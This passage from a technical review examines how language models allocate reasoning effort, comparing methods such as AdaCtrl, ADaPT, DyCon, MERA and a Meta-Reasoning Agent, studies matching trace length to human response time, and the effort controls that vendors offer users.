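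reward = answer + 0.5 × tag + 0.5 × brevity

The answer is worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The tag is worth 1 if it matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. Brevity counts only when the model has written Easy, and is calculated as

brevity = [1 + cos(π × length / longest attempt)] / 2

which falls from 1 for a very short response to 0 for the longest of the 16. A response tagged Hard loses nothing for its length.

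The tag and length rewards together barely penalize a model for tagging a hard problem Easy and answering briefly. The false tag loses 0.5, but a response a tenth as long as the longest regains 0.49 through brevity. The main deterrent is that a short response is less likely to be right. On a problem such as C in the first table, where a long trace hardly improves the chance of a right answer, the two tags earn nearly the same reward. If the model correctly tags C as Hard, it will write a long trace that improves accuracy too little to justify its length.

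AdaCtrl's headline saving is a 91% cut in tokens on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, compared with a model trained only on long traces. Most of it comes from the fine-tuning on short solutions:

| 7B model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before any of this training | 73.0%, 629 tokens | 91.6%, 273 | 7.1%, 1,174 |
| Long traces, ordinary reward | 66.8%, 8,422 | 88.9%, 3,897 | 17.5%, 17,924 |
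| Short and long traces, ordinary reward | 73.0%, 3,798 | 90.7%, 370 | 14.6%, 15,941 |
| AdaCtrl | 74.0%, 3,196 | 91.0%, 349 | 19.2%, 15,749 |

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the original model did about as well as AdaCtrl and used fewer tokens. AdaCtrl's advantage is that one model can handle both these problems and AIME, where long traces help.

The tags also follow the benchmarks closely. After training, the 7B model tagged over 98% of AIME problems Hard and over 99% of GSM8K problems Easy, which it could have done by recognising the style of the question. MATH-500 is more informative because it mixes difficulty levels. The model tagged 24% of those problems Hard, and its average length rose from 363 tokens on level 1 to 6,257 on level 5. But those levels are human ratings, so the rise doesn't show that the model judged its own chances of solving the problems.

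Huang and colleagues also forced one tag on every problem, which gives a rough idea of the effect of a wrong tag. Forcing Easy on AIME 2025 lowered accuracy from 19.2% to 10.0%. Forcing Hard on GSM8K raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but the model used six times as many tokens. On MATH-500, forcing either tag gave accuracy about 3 points lower than letting the model choose.

#### Why ADaPT rewards the choice of mode separately

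ADaPT also has two modes, one with a full reasoning trace and one with a short rationale or none. The first token of the response selects the mode. Li and colleagues argue that this token determines how much the model reasons, while the later tokens mostly determine whether the answer is right. A length penalty on the whole response penalizes every step of a long, correct argument for a choice made at the start. But if the reward is for correctness alone, the model has no incentive to choose the short mode and ends up reasoning at length about everything.

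They therefore reward the whole response for being right, and give the first token an extra reward when it selects the long mode:

extra reward = α × (γ − S) + (1 − α) × (L − S)

S and L are the success rates in the short and long modes. The method measures them by starting half of the attempts at each problem in the short mode and half in the long mode. The first part of the formula favours the long mode when S is below a required success rate, γ, and the second part favours it when L is higher than S.

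With α and γ both at 0.5, the reward for the three problems in the first table would be −0.22 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.23 for C. This is right for A and B, but on C it encourages a long trace that raises the chance of success by only one point, because the first part of the formula depends on failure in the short mode, regardless of whether the long mode would do any better.

| 7B model, average of seven sets | Accuracy | Tokens |
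|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.3% | 1,540 |
| ADaPT, always short | 57.9% | 423 |
| ADaPT, always long | 63.7% | 1,569 |
| ADaPT, own choice | 62.7% | 1,031 |

The long mode matched the model trained with the ordinary reward, which supports separating the two rewards. Its reasoning was no shorter, because the reward does not discourage unnecessary steps once the model has chosen to reason.

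Choosing modes at random can also save tokens, so a fair test of the model's judgement is whether it beats a random mix of modes with the same average length. ADaPT scored 76.8% on MATH-500, where the random mix would score 72.9%, and 90.8% on GSM8K, where the mix would score 86.7%. On olympiad problems, ADaPT scored 35.8% and the mix would score 36.2%. The model seems able to pick out which school and competition problems need a trace, but its choices were no better than random on the olympiad problems, the hardest of these sets.

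### Stopping when the answer settles

Early-exit rules leave the model's training alone. They ask for a trial answer at points along the trace and stop when the model seems sure of it. One measure of sureness is entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one possible answer. Four equally likely options give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is right, and that is the weakness of any rule based on it. Take the Python question from Boppana and colleagues, where a probe's confidence in a wrong option reached 90% before the model corrected itself. If the other three options share the remaining 10% equally, the entropy is 0.63 bits. A rule with a threshold of 1 bit would stop there and submit the wrong answer. If the model had instead put 60% on the right option, the entropy would be 1.6 bits and the rule would keep going.

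A rule that waits until the trial answers stop changing has the same blind spot, because a firm mistake doesn't change either.

In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DEER, a rule of this sort that stops the reasoning once the model's confidence in a trial answer is high enough. The table compares its results with those of their own method on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Model | Without a rule | DEER | DyCon |
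|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0%, 13,008 tokens | 49.2%, 9,839 | 53.3%, 10,906 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.3%, 21,493 | 66.7%, 12,728 | 86.7%, 18,867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.7%, 12,746 | 76.7%, 7,619 | 76.7%, 10,536 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.3%, 13,364 | 70.0%, 10,087 | 73.3%, 12,794 |

DEER cut Qwen3-14B's token use by 40% without reducing accuracy, more than twice the reduction DyCon achieved. On Qwen3-4B it cut token use by about as much, but the model solved five fewer problems out of 30. Whether DEER's rule is safe depends on how often a particular model is confident in a wrong answer partway through its reasoning, which can't be determined from the entropy. Dynasor-CoT, which stops after trial answers agree several times, lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 70% to 60%.

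#### A running estimate of difficulty

DyCon replaces the decision to stop with a gentler push, which gets stronger as the problem seems to get easier. It works like this:

1. The model solves 600 problems from MATH. At every paragraph break, the method records the activations and how many tokens are left before the trace ends.
2. A linear regression learns to predict the remaining length from the activations, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The prediction, d, serves as the estimate of remaining difficulty.
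3. On a new problem, the method calculates d at each paragraph break.
4. It then lowers the scores of words such as "wait", which tend to start another round of checking. A word whose score is m above the vocabulary's average loses (1 − d) × m when d is low, and (1 − d) × √m when d is above a threshold.

For example, a word with m = 9 loses 7.2 if d is 0.2, which cuts its odds by a factor of more than 1,000. If d is 0.8, it loses 0.6 and its odds fall by less than half. The model can keep reasoning in both cases because it doesn't need those particular words to continue.

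Remaining length is a questionable measure of difficulty because it includes any tokens the model was going to waste. If a model habitually checks a finished answer five times, the estimate d will be high during those checks, and DyCon will ease its suppression of checking when it should increase it. If d is low while the problem is still unsolved, DyCon will suppress checking that the model needs. The main version of the method never raises the scores, so it can't make a model continue when it would otherwise give up too early.

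Across four models, DyCon cut tokens on MATH-500 by a modest 10% to 27%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. Although its regression was trained only on mathematics, DyCon also saved 19% to 33% on graduate-level science questions without lowering accuracy. When Tu and colleagues replaced the running estimate with a constant push, the 7B model scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.3% with DyCon. The constant push also cut tokens much further, so some of that gap comes from how strong the push was rather than from its being constant.

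### Handing the decision to a controller

#### Separate segments in one model

Ha and colleagues use a single model but split its trace into reasoning segments and control segments. To make training examples, they let a DeepSeek model reason until it wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then assessed the work so far and wrote an instruction to continue, backtrack or stop, and the first model resumed. They trained their model to imitate these traces, then applied reinforcement learning based only on the control segments. GPT-4o scored each control segment by how closely its meaning matched what Llama had written.

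The resulting method, MERA, raised the 7B model's average on five sets of mathematics problems from 71.2% to 76.0% and cut its tokens by 38%. Imitation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the tokens saved. On AIME 2024, control statements fell from 44 to 17 per trace, but their average length rose from 15 to 37 tokens, so the model wrote nearly as much control text as before. It saved tokens by writing less of the reasoning that control statements had triggered.

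Llama's judgement is the estimate here, and the reward for control doesn't depend on whether that judgement was correct. If Llama wrongly judged an answer finished, the model still gets a high score for agreeing. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because the trained model was more accurate than the two-model arrangement that produced its training data, by 3.1% on MATH and 5.3% on the AMC 2023 competition. It was also about four times as fast.

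Some of MERA's gain in accuracy may come from the token limit. Ha and colleagues stopped every response outside AIME at 8,192 tokens, and the original 7B model scored 86.9% on MATH-500, compared with 91.0% for MERA. Tu and colleagues measured 92.0% for the same original model. A shorter trace is more likely to finish before the limit, so a method can appear to improve reasoning when it has only kept responses from being cut off.

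#### A loop of prompts

*Cognitive Demand Steering* needs no training. Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*, have a model rate each problem from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and spatial reasoning, and track the four highest. In each round, further prompts ask how much of each demand remains, how uncertain the solution is and whether it is looping or contradicting itself. The answers set the effort for the next round:

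effort = 0.45 × highest demand + 0.25 × average demand + 0.75 × uncertainty + 0.75 × instability

Uncertainty and instability run from 0 to 1. For example, with remaining demands of 4, 2, 1 and 1, an uncertainty of 0.2 and an instability of 0, the effort is 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 2.45, which rounds down to level 2 of 5. A model given a controller prompt then writes the next instruction, and a model given a worker prompt carries it out. The loop repeats until the evaluator declares the problem solved or 12 rounds have passed.

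The model itself reports every number in the formula, and a worked example in the paper shows how those reports can be wrong. On a programming problem about swapping two pieces on a graph, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a textbook algorithm that didn't fit. Over the first three rounds, its reported uncertainty and remaining demand fell almost to zero. In the next round, it checked unusual cases and found a graph on which the algorithm fails. Its reported uncertainty jumped to 0.8, and it changed its approach and eventually solved the problem. If it had stopped when uncertainty was low, it would have submitted the wrong program. It caught the error because it had also listed specific cases to test.

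On six sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming, Gemini averaged 84.2% with the loop, 69.9% when told to reason step by step, and 66.7% when asked directly. But the direct calls are a very weak baseline. GPT-5.4 solved 5% of AIME problems when asked directly, while Tu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model solved 83% of those from 2024 by reasoning normally. Gemini also finished about 96% of problems in a single round, so repeated monitoring cannot explain most of its gain.

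To isolate the effect of the demand ratings, Scoville and colleagues removed them and fixed effort at the maximum. The three models' averages fell by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 points, so most of the benefit must come from the rest of the loop. Adjusting effort could still be worthwhile if it saved enough tokens, but the researchers acknowledge a significant overhead and don't give token counts.

#### The Meta-Reasoning Agent

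In September 2026, researchers at Meta extended the idea to much longer tasks. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separate workers, which attempt the task, from a controller, which decides what they should do next. Each cycle of the controller has four stages:

1. Assess updates a short written account of the run and gives each new piece of work a verdict, such as likely correct or fundamentally flawed.
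2. Propose lists what the workers could do next. This stage isn't told the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas get considered.
3. Evaluate weighs the options against the budget and picks one.
4. Dispatch writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results they will see, or stops and submits an answer.

Evaluate is a rough version of the value-of-computation decision, in which the model writes a judgement of what each option is worth instead of calculating it. The controller's own calls also count against the budget, so a cycle that uses c calls for control and w calls for work reduces the remaining budget by c + w.

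For comparison, the researchers built a simpler agent that uses the same workers but makes each decision in one call, with the whole history in view. The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher with all three models on all four benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 to 4.2 points on each benchmark. The benchmark with the largest allowance, 1,200 calls, requires the agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behaviour. With GPT-5.5, the Meta-Reasoning Agent's programs passed 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent's.

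When the budget is small, the controller can use more of it than its benefit justifies. With 400 calls for the same task, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% using the Meta-Reasoning Agent and 62.7% using the simpler agent. With 1,200 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did better, scoring 67.2% against 65.3%.

Both agents had the same call allowance, but with GPT-5.5 on the program task, the simpler agent stopped after using about 18% of it, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of it. Some of the gain therefore came from doing perhaps five times as much work. Opus is the better comparison because the simpler agent went from 376 to 768 calls there and gained only 2.6 points.

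The controller was often much better than the workers at judging their work. On 30 olympiad-level proof problems, Gemini workers' confidence in their own proofs had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. The workers and the controller used the same model, so reviewing a finished proof separately can reveal errors that the worker's confidence doesn't reflect. With GPT-5.5 on a set of long reasoning problems, however, the difference almost disappeared.

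A mistaken judgment is hard to correct in this design, because the controller carries forward only its short summary and may never reread good work it has dismissed. Dahal and colleagues found that the agent did worse than the simpler method it was compared with on one kind of task, chess problems. In the runs they sampled, extra checking seems to have cast doubt on answers that were already right.

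### How strong is the evidence?

| Method | Models tested | Tests | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCtrl | 7B to 14B | Mathematics | Included in token counts |
| ADaPT | 3B and 7B | Mathematics, common sense, science, exam questions | Included in token counts |
| DyCon | 4B to 32B | Mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge | Estimator writes no tokens |
| MERA | 1.5B to 14B | Mathematics, 300 exam questions | Included in token counts |
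| Cognitive Demand Steering | Three commercial models | Mathematics, science, programming | No token counts |
| Meta-Reasoning Agent | Three commercial models | Proofs, visual puzzles, long reasoning, programs | Included in calls, but calls vary in length |

The papers on trained methods, which use small models, count tokens more carefully than the papers on controllers, which use strong ones. Together they don't yet show whether a strong model with a controller beats the same model reasoning for longer with the same total compute.

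Most of these methods are trained and tested on mathematics because its answers are easy to check, and the training and test problems are often similar. MERA's training set includes AIME problems up to 2023, and its tests include those from 2024 and 2025. DyCon fits its regression on MATH and uses MATH-500 as one of its main tests. This overlap matters most for methods that use a confidence threshold. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH was far less well calibrated on AIME, so a threshold that is safe on one dataset may stop the reasoning too early on another.

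Results for the same method can also differ considerably between studies. Tu and colleagues found that DEER halved the tokens used by the 7B DeepSeek model on AIME 2025 and left accuracy unchanged at 36.7%. With the same model and benchmark, Ha and colleagues found that DEER cut tokens by 30% and lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 39.6%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so differences in sampling and token limits can easily change which method appears best.

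#### What would count as adaptation

Even a reliable saving on a benchmark doesn't establish that a model adapts. In November 2026, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argued that accuracy, traces and token counts all describe behaviour that has already happened. To find out whether reasoning adapts, one has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes to match. They look for three properties:

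- **Relevance.** The model responds to changes that matter and stays fairly stable under changes that don't.
- **Specificity.** The part of the reasoning that changes is the part the new information bears on.
- **Consistency.** Similar changes produce similar responses across many problems.

Kim and Kim apply this at two scales. Across tasks, a researcher might change either a puzzle's surface or its underlying rule while keeping the other the same. Within a task, the researcher might introduce a counterexample and check whether the model revises the hypothesis it contradicts. Kim and Kim also want researchers to fix and report the budget, because otherwise a system that learns from a failed attempt looks the same as one that keeps guessing until something works.

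That last distinction matters for the Meta-Reasoning Agent. Its clearest improvement was that more runs contained at least one right answer, with a gain of 20 percentage points for Gemini on the proofs. Extra attempts alone could produce that gain. In the method's favour, the number of worker outputs on those proofs roughly doubled while the recorded links between them grew about tenfold, so workers were receiving far more of each other's results. Testing whether those results changed what the workers did would require an intervention, such as removing one critique and rerunning the next step.

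The same approach would show whether AdaCtrl and ADaPT judge a problem's difficulty or only recognise its type. A researcher could take an AIME problem and change one condition so that the answer follows in a single line, keeping the rest of the wording and the style the same. A model that judges the problem should switch to a short response, while one that has only learned what AIME problems look like will tag it Hard and write 15,000 tokens.

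## Do models spend effort where people do?

Human-aligned control, the last of the three open challenges in Wu and colleagues' survey, can mean that a model divides its effort among problems as people do, or that it gives each user the amount of reasoning they want. These goals can conflict, since someone may want a quick answer to a problem that most people would think about at length. The first goal is easier to study, because researchers can compare the length of a model's reasoning trace with the time people take on the same problem.

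### Trace length and human response time

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) found that a reasoning model tends to write longer traces on problems that take people longer. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 with human volunteers on seven tasks: arithmetic in digits and in words, two kinds of formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC, a set of visual puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and ARC was the most demanding.

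De Varda (2025) reports that the correlation between R1's token count and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task. Across tasks, the correlation between average token count and average response time was 0.97. The 0.57 is more informative, because the 0.97 comes from only seven points and almost any measure of effort would rank a sum below a visual puzzle. A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation within a typical task unexplained.

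Both correlations measure only how closely the model and people agree on which problems need more work. They don't show whether the model reasons for a sensible length of time, because they would stay the same if the model doubled the length of every trace.

### What the critics dispute

In 2026, the journal that published the study also published three criticisms of it, each with a reply from the original team. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the exchange. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing how effort varies with the problem, not the mechanism behind it. The mechanism matters to psychologists who want a model of human thought, but it matters less to a user, who saves money if the tokens go to the right problems.

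In another criticism, Y. Hu argued that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps a model produce its next tokens without recording the computation behind the answer. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models trained from scratch and calls the correlation between trace length and problem difficulty brittle. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can predict human response times even if the trace isn't a faithful record. Users also pay for the tokens whether or not the trace is faithful.

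Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of the traces. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at several effort settings and with no trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. On 12 addition problems, the model wrote about as many tokens for two-digit numbers as for one-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn to write at length about problems that look hard because their training data pairs harder problems with longer demonstrations.

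The arithmetic result doesn't seem to hold up on a larger set. Hu and Wang used 168 problems to test four things that make arithmetic harder: carrying, a third number, a second digit, and subtracting instead of adding. They ran both GPT-OSS models at three effort settings, and the models used more tokens on average for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The three settings reuse the same problems, so this is closer to 16 independent comparisons than 48. Some of the differences were also small, but this is still better evidence than the 12 problems behind the earlier result.

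The accuracy result arises because the tasks are too easy. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, found that DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, solved every arithmetic, syllogism and logic problem, so longer reasoning could not improve its accuracy. Effort does help where there is room to improve. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort on 160 problems. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third that people found hardest, with no significant gain on the easiest third.

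But if a model can solve a set of problems without a reasoning trace, the tokens it writes on them don't improve its answers, and the match with human response times is a pattern in wasted tokens. Under the value of computation, the model should write almost nothing on any of these problems, including the harder ones. The correlation between its token counts and human response times could then fall to zero without any loss to the user.

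#### Can a model learn the match by imitation?

Vankov and colleagues' account of where the match comes from is harder to reconcile with the evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write long traces from rewards alone, without demonstrations. Hu, Peng and colleagues also tested the effect of imitation by comparing R1 with six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1's traces, and with versions of the same six models without this training. R1's correlation with human response times averaged 0.64 across the tasks. The average was 0.53 for the small models without the training and 0.34 for those trained to copy R1, so copying long traces seems to have weakened the match.

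The paper's explanation is that the imitators stretch their original responses by a constant factor of about 2.44, however complex the problem is. That can't fully explain the result, because multiplying the length of every trace by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. The lengths must also have become more erratic from one problem to the next. Some of this may be noise, because Hu, Peng and colleagues ran each model once per problem, always picking the most probable next token, and Arthur found that this method sometimes sends models into very long loops. When Arthur instead averaged 25 runs with some randomness, GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging several runs might therefore recover some of the correlation the imitators appear to have lost.

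### Judgements with no formal signs of difficulty

A model may recognise that some types of syllogism are hard and write more about them without searching any harder for the answer. Arthur wanted a task where the form of a problem gives nothing away, and chose abductive reasoning, which means picking the best explanation of some facts. In one problem, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. (It was the phone.)

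Arthur timed 120 people on these problems. Longer problems take longer to read, so all the correlations control for length. They ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models, compared with 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scored 0.33, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. So this experiment doesn't establish that the match with people depends on training a model to reason.

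Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task with no right answers. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Davidson designed the pairs to be either easy, with a racist slur in only one post, or hard, with the same slur in both posts or no slur in either. People took about 31% longer on the hard pairs, and six reasoning models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens on them.

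For single decisions, the correlation between trace length and response time was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged all the pairs with the same combination of slurs, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Much of the difference comes from noise in the human times, since one person judged each pair and may have been distracted or in a hurry. Davidson estimates that even a predictor capturing the main effects of every feature of the posts would reach only about 0.26 on single decisions. Averaging random groups of pairs didn't raise the correlation, so the high figures reflect real differences between kinds of decision. They are much weaker evidence that trace length shows whether a person would find a particular decision hard.

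This experiment also weakens the idea that models simply reproduce lengths they saw in training, because the posts all have a similar length and format, and most training rewards are for problems with checkable answers. But Davidson accepts that models may have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons.

### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

These correlations all compare one problem with another. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares attempts at the same problem. Wang separates difficulty registration, which is sensitivity to how hard problems are, from deliberation allocation, which is how an agent distributes further work once it has met a difficulty. Two agents could agree perfectly about which puzzles are hard, yet one might give up on them early while the other keeps working until it fails.

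Wang reanalysed existing data from people and six open-weight reasoning models. The main test used 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles. Across puzzles, the rank correlation between trace length and human time was between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five reasoning models with enough data, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models therefore tended to produce longer traces on puzzles that people found harder, but the tendency was weak.

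To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Wang fitted an equation of this form:

log duration = β × success + puzzle effect + agent effect + error

Success is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Duration is measured in seconds for people and tokens for models. The puzzle effect accounts for some puzzles taking everyone longer, and the agent effect accounts for some agents usually taking longer than others. β then compares the duration of successful and failed attempts. For people β was 0.24, so their successful attempts lasted e^0.24, or about 1.27, times as long as their failed attempts at the same puzzle. The table converts each β into a percentage.

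| Task | People: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Models: successful attempts compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning, people and models analysed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Relational reasoning, analysed together | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

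Wang analysed people and models together on the visual puzzles and found that the ratio of the duration of successful attempts to that of failed ones was about half as large for models as for people (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.61 times). Other versions of the analysis gave a similar or larger difference.

The result on relational reasoning is much less clear, because the direction for models depends on the method. The separate analysis estimates the puzzle effects for models only from the models' own traces, while the joint analysis estimates them mostly from people, who supplied about 20,000 attempts. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few traces could decide the result.

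#### Do people know when to give up?

Wang explains the human pattern as selective persistence, in which people abandon some attempts quickly and keep working on others. Records of people's actions on the visual puzzles give this some support. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halved the time gap between successful and failed attempts, so part of the extra time on successful attempts went into active work.

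However, the data don't identify the participants. Careful people may take longer and solve more puzzles than people who rush. That would make successful attempts longer on average even if nobody gave up on a puzzle they judged hopeless.

#### Is it a mistake to fail slowly?

The models' longer failures don't prove bad control either. A search for lost keys ends when the keys turn up, so failed searches tend to be longer. Suppose every 1,000 tokens give a model a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, and it stops after 10,000 tokens if it hasn't succeeded. Its successful traces will average about 3,800 tokens and its failed ones 10,000. If a right answer is worth 1 and every 1,000 tokens incur a deduction of 0.02, as in the first table, each step was still well worth taking, because its expected gain was 0.2 before the deduction.

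Persistence becomes a mistake when a model continues even though its chance of success has fallen. The text of the failed traces provides slight evidence of this. On the visual puzzles, failed traces contained slightly more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, the share of repeated five-word phrases was 7.4 percentage points higher in failed traces. Repetition probably contributes little, but a model that was stuck may still have had a chance of recovering. Wang proposes randomly giving the same model different token budgets on the same problem and measuring how its accuracy changes.

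Another weakness is that the data contain only one run per model and problem, so the analysis compares, for example, R1's failure on a puzzle with gpt-oss-120b's success on it. If that puzzle is unusually hard for R1, a long failed trace may be a reasonable response to difficulty that the puzzle effect doesn't remove. The four models with the most data also failed between 80% and 95% of the visual puzzles that Wang could score, so the comparison relies on fairly few successes.

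Comparing repeated runs of the same model avoids the first problem. In Shrivastava and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, a model's longer responses to a problem were usually more likely to be wrong. *How AI agents search* (2026) also found that agents' correct answers usually came with shorter traces, but the effects were generally small and some agents didn't show them. The pattern Wang found in models is therefore probably real. The contrast with people is less certain, because it depends on why people's failed attempts are short.

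### Does training fix the pattern?

If a model decides how much effort each problem needs while it works, changing its effort setting might change how closely it matches people. Hu and Wang tested this by running GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six of the original tasks at three effort settings. The average transformed correlation with human response times was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort among problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

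But the setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, they were about the same length at low and high effort, and the differences on the other tasks were modest. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting didn't alter trace length. Their statistical test was also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting has no effect on the match as if it has one, which only slightly favors no effect.

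Results from other tasks are mixed. In Arthur's experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human times did not change significantly between low effort (0.34) and high effort (0.30). But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, GPT-OSS's trace lengths followed human difficulty more closely as effort increased. Traces can grow longer on competition problems than on sums or syllogisms, so the correlation in Arthur's experiment may have stayed stable partly because the tasks were easy.

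Even a perfectly stable match between model and human effort would not show what the model had learned. It might recognise hard-looking problems and write more about them. Or it might have learned a procedure, such as checking each step until nothing is left to check, which takes longer when there are more steps. In that case, training fixes the procedure, but the length of a trace still depends on how the work goes. Under either explanation, a new effort setting that lengthened every trace by the same factor would preserve the correlation but greatly increase the user's bill.

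### Is human allocation a good standard?

People often allocate effort poorly, which weakens the case for models copying them. Wang cites a 1988 paper in which Thomas Nelson and R. J. Leonesio let people choose how long to study material before a memory test. Large amounts of extra study time improved recall little or not at all, which they called the "labor-in-vain effect". People who study this way are treating their hardest material like problem B in the first table, when some of it is like problem C.

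Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. Players thought for longer in positions where further thought was more beneficial, and this relationship was closer in stronger players. Chess players have a clock and a lot of practice, and they find out quickly whether they thought for long enough. A volunteer solving unfamiliar puzzles has much less reason to ration time well. If models are to be compared with people, skilled players under time pressure are a better standard than average response times in an experiment.

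Davidson's content-moderation task shows that people and models can agree on a questionable use of effort. Both spent longest on pairs of posts that were similarly offensive. But if two posts are almost equally bad, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so careful thought gains little. On the 20% of pairs where the models reasoned most, they made the same choice as the human participant only 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of those pairs may have differed in ways that deserved attention, such as how many people had seen each post, but for the rest a quick guess would have been nearly as good.

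People do worse on some tasks when they think more. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested language models on several such tasks. On three of them, models were much less accurate when they reasoned step by step. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, for OpenAI's o1-preview compared with GPT-4o. On the other tasks, reasoning helped, hurt or made no difference, so human failures are an imperfect guide to when a model should stop thinking.

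A good allocation of effort for people may also be a bad one for a model, because different problems are hard for each. In the tests by Hu, Peng and colleagues, people answered 72.1% of relational problems correctly and 81.6% of intuitive ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces scored 89.5% on the relational problems and 52.8% on the intuitive ones. If the model allocated its reasoning by what is hard for people, it would reason most about relational problems, which it was better at.

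Larger models can have the opposite problem, where nearly everything people find hard is easy for them. GPT-OSS, for example, writes long traces on competition problems it can reliably solve. A model like this might match people's effort more closely than one that had learned what it can do, and waste more tokens as a result.

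## How can people get the amount of reasoning they want?

The user has to tell the model how much a right answer is worth, how much harm a wrong one would do and how much time is available. Suppose a nurse about to give a medicine asks for its maximum safe dose, and someone arguing with a friend about a hospital drama asks the same question. Another 5,000 tokens of checking would improve both answers equally, but only the nurse has a good reason to pay and wait for it. Even a perfect estimate of the model's chances of being right would not show which of the two is asking.

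### What users can set

The main control is the effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels (low, medium, high, extra high and max) and uses high unless the user changes it. The level affects everything the model writes, including its use of tools, but doesn't set a strict token budget. At low effort, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than at higher levels.

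OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept "none". GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode that does more work on each request at any effort level, and OpenAI charges for the extra work. Both companies' models also adjust how much they reason within a level. Claude can skip thinking entirely, and OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every setting.

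Users have other ways to limit reasoning:

| Control | What it limits | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | Thinking, writing and tool use | Loosely |
| Output cap | Tokens in one response, including thinking | Strictly, even if the model hasn't answered yet |
| Task budget (Claude only) | Tokens across a whole agent task | Loosely, with a running countdown |
| Written request | Thinking on one message or in one conversation | Unreliably |

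Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the control most like the shared budgets in the earlier experiments. A programmer gives Claude a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a task, and Claude sees a countdown of how many remain. The programmer can extend the budget partway through, and Claude may overrun it to finish an action. The feature is still in beta and isn't available in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A countdown alone may not be enough, since the agents in R³-Bench could also see their remaining budget and often failed to adjust.

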